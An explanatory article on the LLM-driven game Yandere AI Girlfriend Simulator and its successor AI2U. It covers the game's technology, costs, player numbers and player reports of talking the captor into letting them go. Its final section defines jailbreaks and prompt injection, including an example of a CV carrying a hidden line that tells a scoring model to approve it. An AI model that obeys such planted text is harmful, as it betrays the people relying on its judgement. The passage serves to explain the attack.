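# Yandere AI Girlfriend Simulator: talking your way past a chatbot captor

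## What the game is and how it works

*Yandere AI Girlfriend Simulator ~ With You Til The End* is a free computer game from 2023. The player wakes in the apartment of a catgirl, a young woman with cat's ears, who has fallen in love with the player and intends to keep them there. To escape, the player can talk to her, search the rooms or run for the door. A language model, a program trained on text to generate replies, produces her lines during play, so the player can say anything to her and get an answer. She has a knife and may use it if the conversation goes badly enough.

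A yandere is a stock character of Japanese fiction whose love turns possessive and violent. According to a Kotaku article on *Yandere Simulator*, an unrelated game, the word combines *yanderu*, "to be sick", and *deredere*, "lovestruck". Anime viewers can recognise the type by her swings in and out of relative calm.

The makers published the game as a one-level demo on itch.io, a site for independent games. The credits there name DGSpitzer, vivyhasadream and AlterStaff, the name the studio has used since. In the setup guide, AlterStaff's *Yandere AI Girlfriend Simulator (Demo)*, the developers call themselves "a small team of two" and say they built the game in less than a month. It was out by 23 April 2023, when they posted a small urgent fix. One player commenting under the guide counted two endings, a win and a loss.

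A paid successor, *AI2U: With You 'Til The End*, came out on itch.io as an open beta in 2024 and on Steam in January 2025 under Early Access, Steam's label for unfinished games already on sale. AI2U has several levels and captors, and its trial version is a different program from the 2023 demo. Nearly everything AlterStaff has disclosed about its technology concerns AI2U.

### From a typed sentence to a captor's action

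Suppose the player types, "I'm hungry, shall we go to the kitchen?" AlterStaff has described parts of what happens next in guides, patch notes and replies to players. We have to infer the rest from how the games behave.

The program sends the sentence to a language model over the internet. In the 2023 demo, the model comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Each request includes the player's own API key, a private code that lets the program use the model at the player's expense. This step is well documented because players had to set it up themselves. AlterStaff warns that a fault in the connection or the OpenAI account can leave the game showing only the word "thinking".

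If the model received only the player's remark about the kitchen, it would answer as ChatGPT, a polite assistant. The game also has to send hidden text that tells the model whom to play and what she wants. Programmers usually call these character instructions a system prompt. It is safe to infer that AlterStaff uses them, and AI2U hints at what they contain. The catgirl's computer has a password, and *AI2U With You 'Til The End Hands-On Preview* (De Ita, 2025) reports that talking about her favourite food is one way to find it. A player of the Steam trial version complained that she sometimes answered an opening remark about something else by declaring her favourite food a secret, and AlterStaff acknowledged that she was "obsessing" over it. Most likely, her instructions tell the model to keep the food secret, and this led it to mention the secret before anyone had asked.

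In AI2U, at least, the game also reports what the player is doing to the model. The developers promise on Steam's *AI2U* page that the captors "see and hear what you are doing", and the patch notes support a modest version of that claim. AlterStaff's *V.0.4.8 Patch Notes* (2024) record that until May 2024 the game generated a line of dialogue for every player action, which it could hardly have done without sending those actions to the model. There is a smaller clue in the notes for the first Early Access patch, reproduced on SteamDB, a site that archives data from Steam. AlterStaff had renamed one of the catgirl's outfits from "Goth" to "Jirai Kei", and warned that she might still call it goth when asked. One would expect this if the model reads a written description of her clothes and nobody had yet updated it.

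A model used in this way normally has no memory of earlier requests, so the program has to send the previous conversation with each new one. AlterStaff's *V.0.5.6.5.2 Hotfix* "significantly increased" the captors' memory, probably by sending more of the transcript.

The chatbot replies in text. In the 2023 demo, Microsoft's Azure speech service reads the reply aloud only if the player has supplied a second key. AI2U needs no key from the player. It sends its text to speech services from MiniMax and Azure, according to a developer's comment on AlterStaff's *AI2U* page.

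AlterStaff has said least about the last step, from words to movement. It told a disappointed customer of the AI2U beta that the characters' physical actions "are limited to what they're programmed to perform", so something must select from a fixed set of actions such as walking, sitting, dancing and attacking. The model might return a label with the spoken line, such as a command to walk to the kitchen, or ordinary code might search the exchange for cues. Either would fit what players see when the step fails. One player reported that the catgirl announced she would get her wallet and order food, but stayed in the living room for ten minutes. The developers advised giving her "a verbal nudge" by inviting her to a particular room.

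### What the model writes and what the code settles

In these games, the character can say she will open the door without it opening, and the player can leave only once it is actually open. One player of the 2023 demo got the catgirl to promise to open the door, waited, and concluded that the promise was only text from GPT. Another player, in a comment to AlterStaff, said that she would sit on the sofa when asked but would not get up again without an explicit request.

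AI2U's patch notes show fairly clearly which parts of the game are handled by code rather than by the chatbot. Code randomises the computer's password and places the apartment keys. It also controls how violence escalates. Since autumn 2025, an angered captor has been more likely to go through what AlterStaff's *V0.5.9 Patch Notes* call a "warning attack phase" before the final chase. Code also sets conditions for endings. Since the hotfix that lengthened the captors' memory, the "Killed by Catgirl" ending unlocks only after the player has unlocked the door, whatever the catgirl said beforehand.

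Hugs involve both the language model and the game's code. The developers added them as a programmed action in a 2025 patch (SteamDB, 2025), and either the player or the captor can start one. A later update, described in AlterStaff's *V.0.5.6 Patch Notes*, stopped captors from starting hugs on uneven ground, such as steep stairs, because the two bodies did not line up. The code blocks these hugs even when the model writes affectionate dialogue.

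The developers suggest role-playing actions that the game doesn't support. If a player types "*raids the catgirl's fridge*", using asterisks to mark an action as is conventional in online role-play, the catgirl will probably reply with a line in which she raids it too, without the game having to change what's in the fridge.

Still, the model's output can affect the game. A player of AI2U asked the witch, the second captor, for an item that matters to an ending, and got it without first solving the required puzzle. Another player replied in the comments on AlterStaff's page that this happened more or less at random, whenever the AI interpreted the player as asking for the item. The program apparently hands over the item when the witch's reply says she is giving it away. Persuasion works only where the programmers have connected the conversation to an action, and otherwise just produces agreeable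 text.

The game also depends on AlterStaff's server. When the server was faulty in September 2024, AI2U players who tried to chat met "instant death", according to AlterStaff's *V.0.5.0 Patch Notes* (2024). A technical failure can evidently cause a captor to kill the player without any provocation.

### What AI2U added

The successor expanded the original's one room and one mood into something closer to a conventional game with a language model inside it. It centers on a trust level, which tracks how well disposed the captor is to the player. De Ita, who previewed the game in January 2025, raised it by talking to the catgirl and joining in her hobbies, and saw a smiling emoji with hearts appear over her head as it rose. Trust falls when the player explores the apartment alone, takes too long to answer her, or bumps into her by accident. With enough trust, the catgirl may reveal the computer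 password outright, and she may let the player leave or go with them.

AlterStaff has continued to add effects to the trust score. Captors are calmer when trust is high, and since September 2025, according to AlterStaff's *V0.5.8 Patch Notes*, those who trust the player have been more likely to walk about and do things unprompted. The same update let players give the catgirl a dish they had cooked successfully. How the program computes trust is less clear. The preview suggests that it combines ordinary game code with a language model, since the game can detect a push without a language model but would need one, or at least do much better with one, to tell a kind remark from a cold one.

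Before release, the developers advertised on Steam that levels and objects would change between rounds, so a player could not simply memorise where the key was. AI2U's characters include Eddie, the catgirl, and Elysia, a witch in a cabin. The October 2024 update, described in AlterStaff's *V.0.5.1 Patch Notes* (2024), added Estelle, a hologram on a space station, and let Eddie look at and comment on whatever the player paints in her studio. Eiona, a siren on an island, came later. Each level has several endings, including escaping alone, escaping together and dying.

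The game uses word filters on the conversation between the player and the model. On Steam, the developers say that they keep the dialogue "appropriate and comfortable for most players". The filters have been too broad. De Ita's catgirl once lost her temper over a misspelling of "butter" that she took for a curse. AlterStaff's first Early Access patch adjusted the filter to stop it "unfairly flagging" that word, and a later patch removed several "overstrict keywords", including "Poo". A list of forbidden strings, rather than the captor's judgement of what the player said, may have caused outbursts like the one over butter.

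The model behind the captors also changed. The AI2U beta at first ran on tokens, prepaid credits for conversation, and from August 2024 players could again supply their own OpenAI and Azure keys. AlterStaff's *V.0.5.2 Patch Notes (NO MORE TOKENS)* then announced the end of the credits. AlterStaff now names Google's Gemini as the default model for text and keeps OpenAI keys as an option for people who bought the game on itch.io. Lords of Gaming's *PAX East 2025*, a preview from May 2025, says a ChatGPT interface interprets the player's input. The developers are better placed to know which model the game uses, and in autumn 2025 they were referring players to Gemini's usage policies. The preview therefore probably describes an earlier setup or the optional OpenAI one.

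The date matters when comparing stories about the game, because the same plea typed to "the catgirl" in 2023 and again in late 2025 would ordinarily have gone to models from two different companies, with different training and character instructions. If it worked the first time and failed the second, the difference may have had nothing to do with how well the player argued.

### Why a yandere suits a language model

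Over a conversation, language models lose track of what they agreed to, repeat themselves, and change tone for no visible reason. Players would call this broken in a shopkeeper or quest-giver, but a yandere is contradictory by design, so much of what the model gets wrong can pass as part of her personality.

A player of AI2U reported as a glitch that Eddie agreed to open the door and then got upset when it opened, although the game still awarded the "escaped together" ending. AlterStaff, the developer, replied that the captors are "like that sometimes" because of their passionate personalities and "bot brain". It said her being upset was not a fault as long as she did not immediately kill the player for unlocking the door, and that an apology or a change of subject would usually calm her down. This explanation matches the design fairly closely, since the game's code had already counted the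 escape and the model's upset response could not change the ending.

De Ita also excused the girls' habit of repeating phrases about doing anything to stay by the player's side, which she found understandable in characters so obsessed.

AlterStaff also disguised technical errors as the captor's dialogue. When a beta player ran out of tokens, lost the internet connection or hit a server problem, she would respond "Don't say that" or "Don't say such things". This keeps the fiction intact, but the player cannot tell whether they have offended her or hit a technical fault. The same phrase also appeared as a bug, when Eddie kept saying it about players' paintings. Her reactions are therefore an unreliable guide to which arguments move her.

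*Doki Doki AI Interrogation*, a Japanese game from the same spring, reverses the roles by making the player a police officer who questions a murder suspect played by the language model. *ChatGPT used to make AI-powered interrogation game* (Mosier, 2023) describes the original, in which the player types up to seven questions or statements to try to get a confession, and the suspect's heart rate climbs depending on how the questioning goes. A round takes about ten minutes.

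Its developer, Yamada, had trouble with a suspect who talked too readily. In an interview, PreMortem.Games' *'Doki Doki AI Interrogation'-developer YAMADA explores the role of AI in games*, he recalls that ChatGPT tended to give secrets away and that he experimented with its instructions for a long time. He solved the problem by making the suspect "drunk" and unable to remember. An order to keep a secret conflicts with the model's training to share information as a helpful assistant, whereas drunkenness gives the suspect a reason within the story to have little to tell. Eddie's possessiveness similarly gives her a reason to refuse to open the door.

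Yamada also explains more than AlterStaff does about how conversation becomes a game. He gives ChatGPT the initial facts of the case, then sends it the player's text. The model writes the suspect's next line and rates how frightening the interrogation has become. The program uses that rating to control the progress of the game, the music and the suspect's movements. The same model therefore plays the opponent and scores the player. The trust level in AlterStaff's AI2U may well work similarly, but that is a guess.

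Yamada released the game free in web browsers on 28 March 2023, under the name GameCreatorNeko. More people played it than he had expected, and every question they asked added to his ChatGPT bill. Within days he reached his usage limit and took the game down. He asked his Twitter followers whether they would prefer a paid version or one that ran on their own ChatGPT tokens. A paid edition is now on sale on Steam's *Doki Doki AI Interrogation* page, where he warns that changes to OpenAI's services could suspend or end it. The 2023 catgirl demo instead required each player to supply a key, which its developers called "the most practical approach for now".

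## How the game spread and what the figures measure

The 2023 demo seems to have become famous mostly through videos of people playing it. ToolJunction's *About Yandere AI Girlfriend Simulator*, an undated entry in a directory of AI tools, describes the game as "blowing up" on TikTok and YouTube. The entry tells readers to get an OpenAI key, so it must be about the demo, not AI2U.

The size of the 2023 craze is hard to establish because no dated view count or press report from that year has come to light. The dated press coverage cited in Wikipedia's article on AI2U begins in January 2025. In May 2025, when the successor was already on sale, Lords of Gaming called the demo viral. A list of AlterStaff's own posts does survive from 2023. The developers invited players to a Discord server on 8 May, wondered in a headline on 12 July whether someone had reverse-engineered the game, and ran a player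 survey in August. By October they were recruiting playtesters. They clearly had an audience, but the list does not indicate its size.

In comments to AlterStaff on AI2U's itch.io page, players link to videos in which they give Eddie a gift, compliment her new goth outfit or take her on an imaginary trip to the zoo. Some are remakes of videos about the original demo. In each, the player tries out a premise to see how the catgirl responds. Because the model generates new lines every time, another player can film the same idea and get a different result.

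### A million players, or a million downloads?

AlterStaff advertised AI2U on Steam as the work of the people behind a viral hit with "over a million players". Deku Deals, a price-tracking site, carries a version of the text that adds "since 2023". The million therefore refers to the free demo rather than the game on sale. AlterStaff doesn't explain how it arrived at the number. The demo sent its conversations to OpenAI using each player's own API key, so unless it also sent usage data to its makers, the count they could most easily see was itch.io's download tally, and the million players may be a million downloads.

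The two other figures in circulation are less well sourced. AtlasAi, another undated tool directory, lists more than 1.2 million demo downloads and over 400 million video views for AI2U. The entry reads like advertising copy and may well derive from something AlterStaff wrote, but neither number appears in the developers' own descriptions of the game on itch.io and Steam. It is also unclear whether the download figure refers to the 2023 demo or to the free Steam demo of AI2U that AlterStaff released in October 2024. If it refers to the 2023 demo, it would fit well with "over a million players".

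The number of downloads could be much higher than the number of people who played the game. One furious commenter told AlterStaff that he had downloaded the 2023 demo that day and couldn't try it without paying. He would be included in the download count, and perhaps in the million players, without having talked to the catgirl. Someone who downloaded the game again after an update might be counted twice.

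Nobody has published a count of finished games or escapes. A commenter on AI2U's page recalled being killed every time in "the demo" (it is unclear which one) and deleting it after making no progress. A download count would include that player once, however many rounds they played, and wouldn't show that they never escaped.

Views are an even less direct measure of play. Taken at face value, AtlasAi's numbers work out to about 330 video views per download, but not necessarily 330 viewers for each person who installed the game. One fan can account for dozens of views, short clips often play automatically, and a total gathered from several sites mixes different rules for counting a view. Even an exact total wouldn't measure how often players talked their way out. People who make videos tend to keep the funniest or most violent round and discard the dull ones, so a trick that worked once in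 twenty attempts can look reliable.

AlterStaff's newer Steam text calls AI2U a game "loved by millions of fans" and no longer mentions a million players. The new wording is vaguer because a fan may not have played the game.

### What a round cost

The setup guide for the 2023 demo gives two different estimates of what the game costs to play. One of the developers played more than 200 rounds while making it, for which OpenAI charged $18, or at most 9 cents a round. At that rate, the $5 of free credit that AlterStaff expected new OpenAI accounts to receive would have bought about 55 rounds. AlterStaff was probably just being cautious when it promised only "at least 10+ rounds" from that credit, which allows for as much as 50 cents a round. A player who won once and lost once reported spending 13 cents in all, close to the developer's rate.

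In a later discussion of AI2U on AlterStaff's page, another player recalled spending much more, $9 in a single day, on the original demo. At 9 cents a round that would be a hundred rounds, which seems a lot even for an enthusiast. It is more likely that this player's rounds were longer and so cost more each.

OpenAI charges for the text a program sends as well as the text the model returns. Since the program normally resends the earlier conversation with each new remark, every remark costs a little more than the last. If the character instructions run to 400 words and each exchange adds 50, the program has sent roughly 6,000 words in total after ten exchanges and about 55,000 after forty, so a conversation four times as long costs nearly nine times as much. These numbers are illustrative, and the demo may have trimmed old dialogue to save money. But the rising cost per remark could explain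 why a developer running quick tests and a player who talks all evening would report such different costs. One player of the demo told AlterStaff they had talked with the character for three hours.

The $9 figure comes from a player who was defending AI2U's charges against people who called them greedy. One of those critics noticed that the player's account was 25 days old and accused its owner of being a developer in disguise. The account's age is the only evidence for that accusation, and nothing confirms the $9 figure.

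### Getting as far as the catgirl

For many would-be players, the means of payment was a bigger obstacle than the price. To play the 2023 demo with sound, they had to open an OpenAI account, create a key, add a payment method, paste the key into the game and restart it. Then they had to do much the same at Microsoft, where they also had to create a "speech service", choose the free tier, wait for Microsoft to set it up and copy a key and the name of a region. The free tier covered five hours of speech a month, which the developers never used up, but users still had to identify themselves to Microsoft.

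Many commenters under AlterStaff's guide got stuck at one of these steps. A player in Russia couldn't open an OpenAI account, and a Spanish speaker's card was rejected. Someone who paid for everything with prepaid cards found that Azure didn't accept them, and decided that without the voice the game was "not even worth it". Another refused to give card details to a website they would use only once, and one asked whether a stranger would lend them an Azure key. In the comments on a second copy of the guide, one person wrote only "im not paying", and a student told AlterStaff that Microsoft had asked for a company VAT number and didn't recognise his college.

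Some players thought the complaints were absurd. The one who spent 13 cents couldn't understand why everyone was complaining about the key, given the free credit, and another told the man shouting about scammers that none of the money went to the developers. The complaints show that some people downloaded the demo but never managed to play it. We can't estimate from them what share of downloaders gave up, because people whose setup went smoothly had less reason to comment under a setup guide.

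Some people may have watched the game instead of playing it, since a viewer needs no API key, card or Microsoft account, and a video-maker can spend a few cents on a conversation that any number of people can watch. The setup probably led more people to watch rather than play, but this is an inference. No source compares viewers who tried to play with those who didn't, and many horror games that need no API key also have far more viewers than players.

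The arrangement had a large advantage for AlterStaff, because OpenAI would bill someone else however widely the demo spread. With *Doki Doki AI Interrogation*, every new player added to Yamada's bill until he withdrew the free version.

### From keys to tokens to a single price

With AI2U, the developers tried to remove the setup problem by selling access to the chatbot themselves. The open beta cost $9.99 on itch.io and came with 10,000 tokens, as AlterStaff told a player who had asked about using outside keys. Players who ran out had to buy more to continue, which in practice meant buying the game again.

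Many beta players hated this. In comments to AlterStaff, they variously reported that a purchase lasted two hours, 2.6 hours or about four hours. At 2.6 hours, conversation with the catgirl cost nearly $4 an hour. The developers replied that players should be getting more than four hours, especially after a patch that changed how often the characters spoke, and asked anyone who got less to email them. They also suggested switching to a voice generated on the player's own computer, which used fewer tokens. Several people wanted to run the language model on their own computers too, and the developers said they were looking into it.

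Tokens also made failure more annoying. One player, who called the system predatory, complained that the captor started stabbing if they took too long to type, and that the voice recognition kept transcribing "cat" as "catholic". They would rather have paid $30 once than be charged for a death caused by a misheard word. Another player paid about $11 with tax, had about 30 minutes of fun, and then wondered whether that was all, since a free chatbot could have provided the same conversation.

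The player with the $9 bill sided with the developers. This player estimated that if an average customer played for five hours every third day, the first month's conversation might cost $50, when the customer had paid only $9.99. This was an outsider's guess, but each additional hour of play did mean more text for a model that somebody had to pay for, whereas an ordinary game costs its makers little extra when a customer keeps playing.

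Players of the demo had complained about having to supply their own OpenAI key. When the beta used tokens instead, some players, possibly different ones, complained that they couldn't use their own keys. Anyone with a working OpenAI account could buy conversation at cost, while people stuck at the sign-up page needed AlterStaff to handle it for them. A single method of payment was bound to annoy one of these groups, and AlterStaff now lets itch.io buyers use their own OpenAI keys if they prefer.

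The developers dropped tokens in version 0.5.2, which they announced between October 2024 and the Steam release in January 2025. AlterStaff then charged once for the game and promised to contact people who had bought it several times about compensation. AI2U's itch.io page now offers "unlimited chats", and AlterStaff has told a prospective buyer that no further payments are required.

This puts the developers in roughly the position that Yamada found untenable, because each customer pays a fixed sum but costs more to serve the more they talk. It is unclear how the developers cover that cost. Buyers still depend on AlterStaff to keep the service running, and in October and November 2025 it posted notices of two server outages.

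### AI2U on Steam

AlterStaff limited AI2U's free Steam demo to two hours of play. The paid version entered Early Access on 23 January 2025. Steambase, which tracks Steam data, recorded a peak of 299 simultaneous players three days later, and 66 players on 21 May 2026. These figures are compatible with a million players of the earlier demo, since they count a different game and only the people playing it at one moment. But they suggest that most of the earlier demo's audience never became regular players of its successor.

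AlterStaff originally expected the game to leave Early Access at the beginning of 2026. Steambase still listed it as Early Access in May, when the price was $14.99. It is unclear whether it has left since.

By 14 August 2026, AI2U had 1,953 reviews on Steam, 88.5% of them positive, enough for Steam's "Very Positive" label, according to Vaporlens, a site that analyses Steam reviews. Steambase had counted 1,677 in May, with just under 90% positive. If the two sites count in the same way, about 82% of the reviews added over the summer were positive, so newer reviewers were somewhat less enthusiastic than earlier ones.

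Vaporlens also estimates that AI2U has sold about 139,000 copies and earned about $2.1 million. Neither figure comes from AlterStaff's accounts. The revenue figure is the estimated number of copies multiplied by the full price of $14.99, so it leaves out Steam's share and discounts such as the $8.99 sale price recorded by Deku Deals. If the sales estimate is about right, the "millions of fans" must include many people who never bought AI2U.

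The review score depends heavily on who kept playing. Vaporlens sorted 1,242 of the reviews by hours played. Among people with less than two hours, 56% recommended the game, compared with 95% of those with more than twenty. Many of the second group presumably kept playing because they liked the captors, so the difference doesn't show that AI2U improves with time. Critics, who had to review it whether they liked it or not, were more divided.

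## What players and reviewers report about talking their way out

Jean-Karlo Lemus gave AI2U a D in his February 2025 review for Anime News Network. He found that Eddie, the catgirl, would agree to leave her apartment after a little ordinary chat. John Pruitt, who gave the game 8.5 out of 10 at GamingCypher, also got Eddie to agree to leave with him, but she changed her mind at the front door. The commenter who played "the demo" died every time. All three could be describing their own rounds accurately.

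People post these stories because something funny or infuriating happened, and they seldom record what they had said in the ten minutes before. When a trick works, we can't tell why from a single round. The player may have persuaded the character, in which case a weaker argument would have failed. The player may instead have found a gap in the rules, where almost any words would have worked. Or the player may have been lucky, since a language model can answer the same sentence differently each time.

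### Building trust

AlterStaff, the developer of AI2U, intended players to win the captors over. It told a player of the Steam demo that the captors usually cooperate more after the player has "established a rapport". De Ita built rapport with Eddie partly by talking about video games. When she said that she loved *The Legend of Zelda*, Eddie proposed going to Hyrule, where the series is set. Eddie also named a favourite *Genshin Impact* character and commented on team line-ups. De Ita found the lines rather flat and noticed that they often repeated what she had just typed, but the range of subjects impressed her.

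Lemus thought the conversation was empty. When he asked Eddie about the burning city outside and the ominous emails on her computer, she shrugged off his questions and said she wanted to keep him safe because she loved him. After he repaired a parrot statue, she told him about a parrot she had as a child but refused to say more. Yet a player of the beta reported on AlterStaff's page that "a bit of convincing" had got Eddie to talk about the apocalypse. That player was using a different build, and may also have had more of her trust, phrased the question better, or just been lucky.

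Lemus also called the trust system "a crapshoot". He found it hard to judge when he had reached the maximum, and any progress disappeared at the end of the round. Other reviewers found the signs easier to read. Pruitt could see how much favour he had with the captors, and De Ita had the emoji with hearts to go by. According to AlterStaff, a 2025 hotfix repaired the display of a full "Favor-meter". If the fault already existed when Lemus played, it may explain why he found the maximum hard to judge.

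His more damaging observation is that trust may not have mattered. He expected to need a great deal of it before Eddie would go outside, but she agreed after basic chatter. A player who spends half an hour giving her presents before asking will credit the presents. To test whether they help, someone would have to ask the same question in the first minute of twenty rounds and after half an hour of gifts in twenty more. They would also have to count how often the two leave, since Eddie can say yes without following through. Gifts don't always please her, either. One player captioned a video of AI2U by saying that giving Eddie a gift "doesn't go well".

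### Making an excuse

Pruitt wanted Eddie out of the room. Hints such as "Okay, I will wait here" didn't always register, so he told her that he had a headache and wanted some water. She went, though it took some prompting. He then describes getting her to agree to leave the apartment with him. At the front door she said it was too dangerous for him to go. She remembered having agreed, but she took it back. Pruitt didn't get the door open with that conversation, but he did convince her to help him look for the key. (He doesn't say whether the headache and the door belong to the same round. In one playthrough she stabbed him to death for ignoring her too long.)

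The headache may have worked because it gave a possessive carer a caring reason to leave the room. Or Pruitt may have kept prompting until he happened to say something the program could turn into a walk to the kitchen. The second explanation fits AlterStaff's advice to beta players whose captor wouldn't move, which was simply to invite her to a particular room. One could test whether the headache matters by telling Eddie about it in some rounds, just asking her to fetch water in others, and checking whether she goes more often when she hears about the headache.

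Other errands went worse. A player of AI2U's Steam demo asked Eddie to do something and call when she had finished, but she never said she had finished and instead complained that the player didn't care about her. A player of the open beta complained to AlterStaff that the captor wouldn't go and hide during hide and seek, a game that should get her out of the way. She stood there after agreeing to play, so the problem wasn't that she had seen through a ruse.

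Eddie's reversal at Pruitt's door is harder to explain. The beta player whose Eddie got upset at an open door, despite having agreed to it, also posted a video in which much the same happened without the "escaped together" ending. Eddie's character instructions presumably tell the model to keep the player inside, and approaching the door may prompt the model to follow that instruction again. Or she may reconsider at random. If a tester walked her to the door after each of twenty agreements and she balked nearly every time, a standing instruction would be the likely cause. If she balked about half the time, it would be useful to test whether a good answer to her objection, such as saying that the fire outside had gone out, made any difference.

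A bug could also make players lose their companion after they had won the argument. Until September 2025, Eddie would sometimes open her apartment door and then walk off somewhere else, according to AlterStaff's notes for version 0.5.8.

### Redefining the situation

In a comment to AlterStaff, one player of the 2023 demo described three hours of "talking about nothing", a fantasy role-playing session inside the game, and convincing the catgirl that she had dementia. The dementia ploy is the most ambitious one reported, and rather clever, because a captor who can't rely on her memory can't be sure that she ever decided to keep the player or that she hasn't already promised to let them go.

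The player says they had fun, but doesn't say that they used it that way or that the catgirl opened the door. She accepted the premise that she had dementia, but language models playing a character accept premises very easily. Convincing her may have been no harder than getting Eddie to propose a trip to Hyrule. The diagnosis may even have been partly right, because over three hours the program could well have stopped sending the model the beginning of the conversation.

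To test whether the dementia story helps the player escape, a tester could convince the chatbot that she has dementia in half the rounds. In the other half, the tester could convince her of something equally odd but irrelevant to escaping, such as that she was once a sailor. Each round would end with a request to open the door. If both stories work equally well, the chatbot is just being agreeable. The conversations would also have to be the same length, since three hours of friendly talk might persuade her to open the door without either story.

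The same player took three knives away from the catgirl, but she produced another, and the player guessed that her pockets were "quite deep". Disarming her didn't work because either the model could write a new knife into the conversation whenever the story called for one, or her attack didn't depend on having one. In this part of the demo, the gap in the rules worked against the player. The player also complained that she often missed metaphors and "speechcrafts", which makes it less likely that rhetorical skill explains their success with the dementia.

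Sometimes the catgirl redefined the situation herself. Another player of the demo mentioned a photograph of a coffin in the hallway, which disturbed the catgirl. She talked about getting ladders and tools, sat still for ten minutes, fell over for no visible reason and cried that the player had pushed her. Both were then stuck. The cause was apparently a fault in how she moved, so no argument about the coffin could have prevented it.

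### Asking outright

The approach with the best evidence is simply asking for items. One player got the ending item from AI2U's witch this way and asked AlterStaff in a comment whether it was a feature or a bug. A second player has also seen it happen but usually pretends it didn't. Lemus independently reports that the captors may hand over ingredients and other items if the player asks nicely, and he blames the developers for never telling them not to.

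Because three people describe the same thing, a gap in the rules seems a more likely explanation than the players' charm. According to the second player, luck also played a part. Nobody reports asking rudely, but if the witch gave the item just as often to a player who demanded it in the first minute, we could rule out persuasion.

Asking also works for information. When a player of the beta despaired of finding the password to Eddie's computer, another replied on AlterStaff's page that the captor would tell them if they asked. De Ita says this takes enough trust. But a captor can only reveal information that the program has given the model. A player who could already walk outside with the witch wanted to break her contract, one of the tasks in her cabin, and found that she didn't seem to know how either. AlterStaff answered that breaking it should be possible with solid trust, and it may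 be.

The captors' responses to requests also change between versions. A Spanish-speaking player missed an earlier version in which Eddie would, if asked, turn her eyes red or dance holding her keys, a piece of fruit or the knife. When the player made the same requests in a later build, she only sometimes danced with the knife, and her eyes didn't change.

### Deaths that had little to do with the argument

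Many of the failures happened before the player made an argument. In the AI2U beta, players reported that a captor attacked while they were still thinking of what to say or typing it. One suggested that she shouldn't attack while the chat bar was in use. Lemus found that all three captors he met needed constant interaction and would shout from the other side of the house about feeling ignored, which is annoying in a game where you have to search the house. Eddie's computer made this worse. A player of the Steam demo pointed out that they couldn't answer Eddie while using it, so they had to ignore her to read her emails for clues.

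The effect of slow typing is easy to test. A tester could say nothing in twenty rounds and time how long each captor waits. If the times are similar, the captor is acting on a timer, and a player who types a long, thoughtful plea is worse off than one who types "I love you" every thirty seconds.

Deaths after an innocent remark are more puzzling. One player of AI2U told a captor, "you are exactly like my ex girlfriend when you're angry", and she killed them. The player didn't know why. Comparing a jealous captor with a knife to an ex is risky, but the remark also implies that she was already angry, and she might have attacked whatever the player said. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to try the same remark several times on a calm captor and several times on an angry one.

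Another player, in the beta, was discussing anime with a captor who didn't want to give away spoilers. When the player said it was alright because they had already seen everything and didn't care if she spoiled it, she murdered them. Perhaps a model playing someone desperate for affection could treat "I don't care" as rejection, or the message may have taken too long to type. The player also reported dying "every 2 seconds", so the timing may have been a coincidence. Repeating the conversation a few dozen times, with "I don't care" left out of half the attempts, would help show whether those words mattered.

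Voice recognition errors may keep the player's argument from reaching the captor. One beta player blamed their deaths on the voice recognition, which kept turning "cat" into "catholic". Others complained that they couldn't delete a wrong transcription before it went to the captor, and AlterStaff said it would look into a fix. A test of persuasion would have to use typed text, or at least record the transcription.

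The player who said every text they wrote in "the demo" got them killed may have had poor technique, a harsh version of the game, or bad luck. Someone with a one-in-four chance of escaping each round would still lose ten rounds in a row about 6% of the time. Among thousands of players, that would leave many convinced that escape was impossible. Players can just as easily mistake good luck for skill. If a captor grants one request in five regardless of the wording, a player who tries five clever arguments has about a two-thirds chance of seeing at least one appear to work.

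Separating skill from luck takes more rounds than most people would want to play. If a plain request got Eddie out of the room in 20% of rounds and the headache story worked in 50%, a tester would need about 40 rounds of each to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference by the usual statistical standard. AI2U also rearranges rooms and items between rounds, which probably raises the number needed. Maksim Ivanov, who reviewed AI2U for iXBT in February 2026, thought that people who are eloquent in real life have a better time with it. He may well be right, but no published test compares eloquent players with blunt ones.

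### How the captors' tempers changed

AlterStaff has kept changing the captors. In May 2024, the 0.4.8 patch to the AI2U beta made them speak less often and repeat themselves less, and fixed some of the stray "Don't say that" replies. With the patch, AlterStaff also promised more consistent reactions and "emotional stages". The first patch after the Steam release fixed a problem where the witch could get angry repeatedly at seeing her secret room open, however well the player apologised.

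If the later hotfix succeeded in calming trusting captors, building trust became a better strategy in 2025 than it had been when Lemus played. The hotfix also gave captors a longer memory, which could help or hurt a player, because a captor can now remember both her promise to open the door and the player's earlier attempt to sneak out. An update that autumn made warning attacks more common, which should give players more chance to apologise before the final chase. It also fixed a bug that had prevented players from opening the apartment door during that chase, so some players who died earlier could not have escaped that way.

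The looser word filters also helped. Lemus had seen the game censor "butter" as "****er". Allowing such words made some conversations safer, but it did not make the captors any easier to persuade.

Players disagreed about whether the successor, AI2U, improved on the 2023 demo. One who had made videos of both thought AI2U's catgirl was worse at first but later became about as good as the original, "if not better". A beta player found AI2U too restrictive and repetitive and preferred the demo's replies. Reviewers also disagreed, partly because they wanted different things. The Lords of Gaming previewer tried a mixture of expected and unexpected remarks and found the replies "shockingly natural", but didn't try to break the game. Alt Haider found the game repetitive and gave it 6 out of 10 at Twisted Voxel. In the Steam reviews that Vaporlens had summarised by August 2026, natural conversation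 was a leading source of praise and unreliable memory was a common complaint. Those reviews cover many versions of the game, so we can't tell from them whether the memory hotfix failed.

The game has changed again since most of these reports. Chandler's (2026) interview with the developers for the Japanese site Game*Spark, *「ゲームキャラから機能改善要求が来たのは衝撃的でした」* ("It was a shock to get a request for improvements from a game character"), gives 13 August 2026 as AI2U's release date on PC and Mac. Pruitt, Lemus and De Ita all played earlier builds, so a player who tries the headache on Eddie today may get a different answer.

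## What studies and teaching games show about persuading chatbots

Talking Eddie into opening her front door is normally part of playing the game, though it can feel like hacking a chatbot. On Steam, AlterStaff tells buyers of AI2U that "your only way out is to persuade her to let you leave", although a player can also find the key and escape alone. Eddie's character instructions presumably allow the player to win her over, so when she agrees, the model may be doing exactly what the developers asked.

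A jailbreak, by contrast, is an attack in which a user tries to get around restrictions on a model's output, such as its refusal to help with misuse. This definition comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST. The relevant restrictions here are the ones OpenAI or Google trained into the model before AlterStaff wrote its catgirl characters.

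Prompt injection exploits applications that combine a developer's instructions with text from someone the developer has less reason to trust. The model follows orders contained in that text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's program that asks a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it.

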